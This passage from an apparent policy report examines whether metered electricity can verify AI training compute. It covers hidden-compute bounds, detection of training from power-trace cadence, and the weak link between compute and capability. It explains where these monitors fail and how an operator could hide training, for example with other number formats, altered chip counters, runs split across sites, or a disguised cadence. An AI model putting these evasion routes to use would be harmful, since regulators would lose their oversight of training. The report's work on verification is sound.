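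| The chip stays loaded with work throughout the period | 0.059 | 1.6 × 10^18 | No, this is an assumption |

If the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware, it can measure the energy per operation instead of allowing for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues found that measurements differed by 2 to 3 percent across four A100s, and assumed an uncertainty of 0.05 pJ per operation. With that uncertainty, the maximum bound falls to 0.34. With a different make of chip, the uncertainty might be 0.2 pJ and the bound about 0.54.

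However, the re-run is informative only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage the operator used. Otherwise the bound stays at about 1. The paper describes three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the site could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. None of these is ready to use. Once the verifier knows the clock speed, it can look up the matching voltage. Anyone funding research on power monitoring should give priority to reading the clock speed, because the three lowest bounds in the table all depend on it.

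The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from a different assumption about the hidden work. The figure of 0.51 pJ per hidden operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, in 8-bit form on real text. The more efficient of the two configurations they tested used about 2.5 pJ per operation, so the same spare energy would power only a fifth as many hidden operations. This is a sensible estimate for hidden AI work, but the test covered only one layer of one model, and other useful calculations might take less energy.

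The last reduction, to 0.059, comes from ruling out the overhead readings taken before the chip had loaded any work. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly with a trusted instrument, the bound would fall to about 0.03.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a case where the verifier knows that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. The bound then falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions. They argue that a developer secretly training a frontier model would very probably need 16-bit numbers, because training in the 8-bit integer format would not produce a good enough model. This argument is reasonable for the A100, which has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but weaker for newer chips. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 6,144 Blackwell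 chips that used a mix of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

### Why the result does not scale to a site

None of these figures is a bound for a data centre. Multiplying 1.16 by the number of chips at a site would give a precise but unsupported limit, because Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the formula to many machines. The amount an operator could hide depends on how it divides its declared work among chips and number formats.

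The measurements also came from sensors on the chips. A real verifier would use a separate meter on the power supply, which would have its own errors and would also record cooling and electrical losses. Both would increase the uncertainty about overhead and raise the bound. The researchers measured only one model of chip and did not cover its full range of voltages, any of which a dishonest operator could use.

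Newer chips could have quite different bounds. On NVIDIA's GB200, the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, so γ could be 4 instead of 2. If s and b stayed at their A100 values, the maximum bound would rise to 1.56. But s and b would probably change too, so this figure reflects only the change in the capacity ratio.

A verifier can calculate a firm upper limit on a whole site's computing by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed in the fastest available format and by the length of the period. This requires a reliable chip count but no assumptions about energy per operation. A power meter can then help check whether chips the operator has declared idle really are idle.

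### Estimates when the operator cooperates

Energy is a much better guide to computing when the operator truthfully reports what it ran. Enskat and Wiesner tested six kinds of chip in almost 3,000 training runs and found that power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation. One line for each kind of chip predicted power with a typical error of about 10 percent. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1 percent, close to the variation between repeated runs.

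Those errors are for predicting power from computing, but a verifier has to estimate computing from power. Because a chip draws a lot of power even when it computes very little, a small percentage error in power becomes a larger percentage error in computing. For the A100, the single fitted line rises by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of utilisation. At 307 watts, the 11 percent average error for that chip is about 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of utilisation. An estimate of 28 percent utilisation could therefore easily be off by a quarter. If the same slope held for a known format and batch size, a 1 percent error in power would become an error of about 2.5 percent in computing.

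These results are for single chips. Training a large model also takes energy for communication between chips, which Enskat and Wiesner left out. They also expect their method to work poorly for text generation, because chips spend more of their time waiting for memory during that task.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, studied whole servers with eight H100s each. Their model predicted energy use from the number of operations in each training step, with an average error of 11.4 percent. Predictions based on the manufacturer's power rating were off by 27 to 37 percent, mainly because the servers never averaged more than 76 percent of their 10.2 kW rating.

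The earlier estimate of 107 GWh for a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s assumed that servers drew their full 10.2 kW. At 76 percent of that, the run would use about 82 GWh. The difference is more serious when a verifier works backwards from a meter reading. A verifier that read 107 GWh and assumed full power would estimate 10^26 FLOP, when the true figure could be 1.3 × 10^26. The verifier should use measured server power wherever it can.

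The verifier cannot calculate a site's total operations just by reversing the server model, because the model relates power to the operations in one training step rather than to operations per second. The verifier would also need the number of steps in the job and how long they lasted, which the operator's training logs would show.

### Using energy to check a declaration

Energy data are therefore better for checking a declared operation count, as in the earlier AI Act example, than for estimating one from scratch. If the metered energy differs from the predicted energy by more than the expected error, the verifier can ask for training logs or re-run part of the work.

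Such checks are worthwhile even when developers are honest, because operation counts can be badly wrong by accident. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 H100s with a reported utilisation of 54 percent, which appeared to be one of the most efficient on NVIDIA's clusters. The training software had miscalculated the size of part of the model and overstated the number of operations about threefold, so the corrected utilisation was 18 percent. The same mistake in a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would lead the developer to report 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that California's threshold applied.

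A rough energy check might not have caught this error. The chips ran for the same number of hours whichever count was right, and 54 percent utilisation is high but believable. A power model fitted to the chip and workload would be more likely to catch it. If the line that Enskat and Wiesner fitted for the A100 held at such high utilisation, the two counts would imply a difference in power draw of about 160 watts per chip.

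NVIDIA found the mistake using on-chip counters that record how much of the time the matrix-multiplication circuits are active. In controlled tests, an estimate from these counters was almost always within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation once the researchers corrected for padding in the calculations. Across the 608 real jobs, the estimate differed from the reported utilisation by 6.2 points on average, partly because some of the reports were wrong.

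A cooperative operator could give a verifier these counter readings along with its energy data. The two would be useful together because the counters measure activity directly and the operator doesn't control the meter. But a dishonest operator might alter the counter readings before the verifier saw them. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant hardware and trusted software needed to prevent this do not exist yet. Until they do, a large mismatch between declared computing and metered energy is a good reason to investigate, but a close match is only weak evidence that the operator declared everything.

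## Telling training from other work by the power trace

Power use rises and falls regularly as chips train a model together. This pattern, called the training cadence, might distinguish training from other work, though a site's energy total cannot. Three studies from 2026 tested whether software can recognise training from power readings or similar signals. All three report success rates above 95 percent, but none used a meter on a whole data centre.

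### Why training has a rhythm

A developer trains a model on one batch of data at a time. Each chip processes part of the batch and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next batch until the exchange ends. They draw less power while exchanging or waiting than while calculating, so the whole cluster's power dips once per batch. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 percent within a fraction of a second.

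Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this pattern mathematically in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, so a 100 MW job would fall to about 70 MW and recover roughly once a second. They assumed 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second because grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second.

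Some training cycles more slowly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers cycles of 1 to 10 seconds on H100s, or 0.1 to 1 cycles a second. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of grid recordings by Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which a data centre's load cycled about 0.40 times a second, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook the swings for a grid stability problem.

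When servers are handling user requests, their combined power fluctuates without settling on one frequency. Requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the server's software adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Servers handling different users also aren't synchronized with each other. Their combined power does follow people's habits over longer periods. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives the example of millions of people opening the same AI assistant at the start of the workday, but that rise is far too slow to look like a one-second rhythm.

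### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simplest test for training, which looks for a strong cycle in the power trace at one fixed frequency, can miss real runs because their frequency drifts. Each cycle ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a standard fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady frequency but only 23 percent when the frequency typically strayed by 0.4 cycles a second.

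They therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It works as follows:

1. The software splits five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
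3. It divides each strength by the median for that piece and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3, and one at the median scores 0.
4. It finds the path through the pieces, one frequency per piece, with the highest total score. Each step to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so it pays to follow a strong rhythm as it drifts, but rarely to jump between random peaks.
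5. It averages the result over the 36 pieces and flags the site if the average exceeds a threshold, here about 0.91.

The standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every combination. There is always a best path, even when nobody is training. In one simulated example of a site serving users, the best path scored 0.73.

Each simulated site had one main job with 90 percent of the peak computing power, while several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. At the compliant sites, the main job was serving users. The detector therefore had to pick out a large training run against a background of small ones. It caught every run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles a second.

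Kimpson and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate for these results at 1 percent by choosing a threshold that at most 2 of 200 compliant traces would exceed. With so few traces, the true rate could be 3 percent even for the same simulated sites.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate would also be too high for a verifier that acted on single alarms. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, the researchers converted each period's score into a factor, above 1 if the score is unusual for a compliant site and below 1 if it is ordinary, and multiplied the factors together. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. A score that only 1 percent of compliant periods reach gives a factor of 5, so five such periods in a row, or 25 minutes, are enough to trigger the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, this test raised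 three false alarms.

Concealment lowered the detection rate in some of the simulations. The most effective method nearly doubled the computing a small experimental run needed to reach the same result, and the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day.

All of these traces are simulated. Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the newest large sites to test their model against. They did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own inference model, which they have not checked against measured power. They made the simulated inference noisy to give the detector a harder test, but a real service could still be more regular than the simulated one.

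Grid engineers have the same shortage of measurements. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads and found that models of power swings caused by changing workloads were supported, at best, by electrical evidence from laboratory equipment.

### The meter a verifier would need

Kimpson and colleagues also varied the simulated meter. The table shows how often the detector caught an undisguised run in five minutes.

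| Readings a second | Time each reading averages over | Runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | Almost none | Nearly all |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | Almost none | 33% |
| 0.5 | Almost none | No better than chance |

The meter therefore has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averaged over a full second, each reading would cover one complete rise and fall of a one-second cycle, and all the readings would be the same.

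Two readings a second is a bare minimum. At that rate, a meter can properly record only cycles that repeat up to once a second. Faster cycles appear in the data as false slower ones, which the simulated detector picked up. A meter that filtered out fast changes to prevent this would need to take at least 3.4 readings a second. A regulator writing a specification would do better to ask for ten.

Billing data are recorded much too infrequently to show the rapid power swings of a training job. Suppose a job switches between 100 MW and 70 MW once a second and spends two-thirds of its time at the higher level. It averages 90 MW, so a 15-minute billing interval, which covers about 900 of these cycles, records only a total of 22.5 MWh. A site that serves users at a steady 90 MW produces the same figure.

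Grid companies' phasor measurement units are fast enough to record the rhythm of a data centre's power use, and Dominion's recordings show that this rhythm can reach the grid side of the connection, at least at one site. Where batteries smooth the load, it may not.

Control-room data appear to be a poor substitute. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) simulates three data centres, each at its own substation, that share a training job, with one reading a second at each. Its method looks for loads that move together rather than for a particular rhythm. It flagged 52 percent of the periods with synchronised load and 20.8 percent of the normal ones. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers used correlations in the same readings to decide which periods counted as synchronised. They also modelled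 the exchange between chips as a brief rise in power, whereas Ko and Zhu model a drop. The idea could still help a verifier who suspects that a developer has split one training run across several sites, since loads that keep moving together would be a reason to ask about a shared job.

### Two studies closer to the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200, a chip closely related to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference, and 250 of other work, such as sorting, or of the chip idle. The training and inference recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their software classified the recordings into these three groups with 97 percent accuracy, including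 for models left out of its training data.

Training stood out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly when it updates the model's values, a step limited more by memory speed than by calculation. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a random five seconds from a slower run might not. The inference recordings covered reading prompts but not writing answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot does, so the 97 percent figure might not hold for a chip that serves real users.

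Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took far fewer readings but measured more things. Once a second, they read nine of the chip's own counters, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop part to the B200, with up to eight chips working together. Given 30 seconds of readings, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Accuracy was above 99 percent on a chip model left out of the software's training data, as long as that data covered the other eight.

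That false-alarm rate would be a problem at scale. If a site used 10,000 chips to serve users, and the software judged each chip separately, it would raise about 300 false flags every half-minute, so a verifier would have to combine the results across chips and over time. The sample also left out some common work, such as serving many users at once. A dishonest operator might also alter the readings, as they might with the on-chip counters NVIDIA used to check utilisation.

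| Study | Where the readings come from | Readings a second | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site meter, simulated | 20 | 200 training and 200 compliant traces of five minutes at each setting | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught, with false alarms set at 1% |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Three substations, simulated | 1 | 800 seconds of simulated load | 52% of synchronised periods caught, 20.8% false alarms |
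| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one H200 | 10 million | 930 recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on one to eight chips | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |

### From one chip to a whole site

Most of the detail that Gargiulo and Kulp relied on would not reach a site's meter. A chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths out such fast changes, so a whole site's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to rise or fall, according to Cheerla. Gargiulo and Kulp's method was still 95 percent accurate at 38,000 readings a second, but that rate captures far finer detail than the power supplies let through. A site meter also would not capture the extra signals that Rahman and Tajdari used, because it records only electricity.

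A site meter does have the advantage that power swings add up when chips work in step and mostly cancel when they don't. If 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts, their total varies by 2 MW when they are in step, but typically by only about 20 kW otherwise. A lone chip has no others to wait for, so its rhythm is faint. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100, the rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4 percent. The chip studies and the site simulations therefore rely largely on different evidence, so good results in one are no reason to expect good results in the other.

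A site meter also can't show which job a rhythm belongs to. In one simulated test, the software recognised training every time, even though unrelated work made up half of the metered load. But many sites may lawfully train small models, and their rhythms would set off the detector too. To tell a permitted run from one above the threshold, the verifier needs to know how much computing the run used. Energy data put only a loose limit on that amount when the operator may be hiding work, as the hidden-compute bound showed.

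### Other work that looks like training

Because the detector responds to any steady cycle in the right range, other work can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads that were not training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a chip's power-control loop. Even with more information than the path score alone, the software labelled each load as training in at least 97 percent of traces. The test shows that a power trace cannot rule out these causes. It does not measure how often they would occur, because the loads were chosen for their training-like cycles.

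Batch inference is likely to be a frequent cause of training-like power traces at AI sites. A developer who tests a finished model on a large set of questions can run them in groups of equal size, so the load doesn't vary with user demand. The chips then calculate and transfer data in a regular cycle, much as they do in training.

Scientific computing can have the same structure. A climate simulation calculates one step of simulated time on many processors, which then exchange results before starting the next. If each step takes about a second, the rhythm does not help distinguish the simulation from training.

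Some rhythms come from the hardware. The A100's power-control loop produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the chip's load varied. The loops on different chips should be unsynchronized, so their cycles should be hard to distinguish from background noise at a large site. A verifier could also keep a list of known hardware frequencies for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But Dominion's data centre cycled at about 0.40 times a second, within the A100's range, so a verifier that ignored that range might miss real training.

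Fluctuations in a site's power trace may originate outside the site. Cheerla lists an episode in which the voltage on Dominion's network sagged once a second for about two hours. A meter that records voltage as well as power would help a verifier recognise such cases.

### How often a real site would cause false alarms

In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of power-based training detection, and argued that regulators need this figure before they base decisions on the method. The later papers fill only part of the gap, and none measured how often a power meter at a working site would mistake something else for training. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate on real chips, but used nine signals rather than power alone. Gargiulo and Kulp used only power and included a good range of non-AI work, but on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues studied the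 kind of meter a verifier could install, but they set the false-positive rate themselves and tested it on simulated work.

Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with many chips and an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. The best place for it would be a large site whose operator is willing to share logs of what ran and when. Recording power at the chips and at the site's connection at the same time would show how much of the rhythm is still detectable at the connection. The logs would show how many real training runs have a cadence in the range the detector searches, and how often batch inference and scientific jobs trigger it.

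Establishing the false-alarm rate would take the longest, because a usable test needs a very low one. Suppose a regulator monitored 400 sites and started a new test at each one every day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per test, it would have to investigate about 146 false alarms a year. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 3,000 days of data from compliant sites with no false alarms, such as a month of data from 100 sites. They would need more data if false alarms came in clusters, as they probably would at a site that ran the same batch job every night.

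## Judging what energy use says about an AI system's capability

Compute thresholds use the number of operations as a stand-in for capability. But even if a verifier solved these measurement problems and knew exactly how many operations a site had performed, it could infer much less about the capability of the models made there than the thresholds seem to imply. There are several separate reasons for this.

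### How fast the compute for a given result falls

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they can reach a given level of performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the training compute needed for that level of performance falls in a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a common scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. It then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much capability rises with compute alone. The equation is C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168,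 and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed C therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

That figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate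 based on the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed whether a few inefficient models had inflated the result. Three capability levels without those models still gave 16- to 26-fold a year, though one commenter thought the method overestimated progress for other reasons.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that together the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The biggest saving came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one that took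 more compute. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply progress of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but notes that this figure requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

The table shows what it would take in two years, at each rate, to reach a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The electricity column uses the earlier H100 assumptions, so more efficient chips would lower those figures further.

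| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | FLOP needed in two years | Electricity on H100s (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as Epoch AI converts their results | 2.2-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 22 |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 10^24 | 1.1 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.03 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 700. By the top row's estimate, the result would still need a run above the European threshold of 10^25, while by the bottom row's it would take about as much electricity as three American households use in a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the bottom rows underestimate what a small developer would need, because the largest savings appear only in large runs.

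Progress has probably sped up since researchers collected these data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. It measured capability rather than compute saved, so its finding can't be directly converted into a new row.

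### Cheaper to use is not cheaper to train

The fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is easy to confuse with algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

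This is what a user pays to run a finished model, so it also reflects chip prices and competition among sellers. Roodman and Bye find that the cost drops fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, possibly because its owner can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove such effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

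A model that is cheap to use can even be expensive to train, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to reduce the cost of running it. A regulator that lowered its training threshold 13-fold a year based on the price data would therefore be using the wrong number.

### What else a site's computing is for

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), gives the best recent figures on how a developer divides its computing between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of that, and free use at most another 7 percent. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

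A year earlier, the share for paying customers was as high as 44 percent, so a verifier could not rely on a fixed ratio. The figures also measure spending in dollars across a whole company. Anthropic runs its computing as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost. An individual site could be doing only one kind of work.

Developers use most of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It adds that a dollar spent on other research may buy fewer operations than one spent on a final training run, because such work achieves lower utilisation.

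Research use of AI is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A model writing code for an OpenAI researcher does much the same computing as one writing code for a customer, so no one could tell the two apart from power readings.

A large AI site may not belong to a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

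### Capability that does not come from pre-training

Training starts with pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Later stages, called post-training, include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

Post-training can improve a model's capabilities more than its share of training compute suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training improvements can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, but developers have since put far more compute into post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software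 progress*, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about one year's progress at the frontier. A verifier who judged capability by training energy would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, so the work can resemble serving the model to users. California still counts reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold.

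Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The energy used to train the larger model may be on another company's electricity bill from years before. EU law partly accounts for this, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. A verifier would have to trace that data to its source, and energy records would be little help.

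A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This uses more electricity wherever the model runs but doesn't add to the model's training total. Counting operations also captures this gain poorly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as computing capacity.

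For the smallest systems, there is almost no link between energy use and capability. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A computer with one of those cards uses about as much electricity as any other gaming PC.

### One model trained at several sites

Chips training a model constantly exchange results, which is easiest inside one building, but developers have been training across sites for several years. In 2023 Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in more than one data centre, over its own network. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on a single training job.

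Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens (word fragments). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Larger runs have probably followed, but big companies' private networks matter more to a verifier in 2026.

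Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Under the earlier assumptions, 5,000 H100s would perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and draw less than 8 MW. Seven such sites would together pass 10^26 operations, though no single site's electricity use would stand out. They would therefore rather track chips than look for data centres.

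Adding up the energy used at all of a developer's sites would still give a valid upper limit, but only if the verifier knew every site. Verifiers could also check network connections, because training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could answer questions but not train a model jointly with other groups. Training methods that need less communication would make such a cap less effective.

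### Two sites with the same annual energy

A site full of H100s that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. If it only trains models, at 40 percent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, it performs about 8 × 10^26 operations that year. That is enough to train one model at eight times California's threshold, eight models at that threshold, or eighty at the European one.

The second site only serves users. At the 0.24 to 3 watt-hours per chatbot query estimated in the sources cited earlier, it answers between 290 billion and 3.7 trillion queries a year. It produces no new model, but its answers could be used to train one. If answers averaged 500 tokens, 1 percent of them would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens even at the lower number of queries, which is more than the whole training set of INTELLECT-1.

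Most real sites probably fall between these two cases. If a third site used the same amount of energy in a year but divided its operations the way Anthropic divides its spending, about 5 × 10^26 operations would go to training, research and internal use. If final training runs took a tenth of that (an assumption, since the true share is not public for most developers), they would total 5 × 10^25 operations. A single model trained with that many operations would be covered in Europe but exempt in California.

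### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for keeping compute thresholds despite these problems. Besides the usual points that compute is measurable and known early, they argue that a developer using a given algorithm cannot reduce compute without also losing capability. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level would not cover small companies. Testing a model is a better guide to its risk than compute is, but the results come later.

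They therefore want compute used only to select which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations used to determine what the developer must do about them. Similarly, EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, whatever those turn out to be.

Heim and Koessler concede that inferring risk from compute relies on several imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. A verifier who starts from electricity readings must first estimate compute from energy use, which is another weak correlation.

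They were responding to Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. This is a fair defence of thresholds as a filter, because developers whose harmless models are flagged face some extra paperwork.

Later evidence favours Hooker's view that the relation between compute and risk can change quickly, rather than gradually as Heim and Koessler expected. Within about a year, according to Epoch AI, reasoning models had improved performance as much as the Transformer had, at least on some benchmarks. GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. These developments make it harder to assume that regulators would have years to notice such a change, although they don't show that a dangerous model has fallen below a legal threshold.

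The filter remains defensible for laws like California's, which mostly require developers to report and assess risks. If algorithmic gains are larger in larger runs, companies with the most compute should still tend to reach new capabilities first, and their runs are well above the thresholds. The filter works less well for a treaty that tries to keep a capability out of everyone's reach, because the treaty must also stop later developers, who need less compute. At the sixfold rate, a ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 within two years to keep covering the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten propose studying whether restrictions such as bans on research could slow that fall.

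### What an energy figure can support

An energy figure can support an upper limit on the scale of training if the verifier states its assumptions. Suppose a site used 3 GWh in a year, all of it metered. Even if it held only Rubin chips running at 8 bits and full speed all year, it could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, based on NVIDIA's power figure. No model trained entirely there in that year could therefore have crossed 10^26 operations. At 4 bits, the limit would double to 1.5 × 10^26 and this conclusion would no longer hold, so the verifier also needs evidence of the number format.

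There is no similar limit for capability, so someone has to test a model to find out what it can do. A developer who spent all 7.5 × 10^25 operations on one model might match a model that would have taken anywhere from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 operations a year earlier, depending on where in Epoch AI's range the rate of progress falls. The developer might instead have used the site all year to answer questions with a model trained elsewhere.

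## Acting on a discrepancy

A meter reading that does not match a developer's declaration can have many innocent explanations. A verifier therefore needs a procedure that starts with simple, private questions and becomes more intrusive only as the evidence gets stronger. Baker and colleagues outline such a procedure for ambiguous findings under a treaty, and most of it would also suit a domestic regulator.

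### From a mismatch to a penalty

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at one site over 90 days. Under the earlier assumptions, that would take about 64 GWh, but the utility's meter recorded 150 GWh. The extra 86 GWh would be enough for another 8 × 10^25 operations. If all of those operations went into the same model, its training compute would exceed California's threshold.

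| Step | What justifies it | What the verifier gets | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records | Nothing, since it is routine | Metered energy, on-site generation, declared compute | Access to utility data, and a duty on developers to declare |
| Ask for an explanation | A gap larger than the expected error | Chip types, number format, job logs | Power to demand information |
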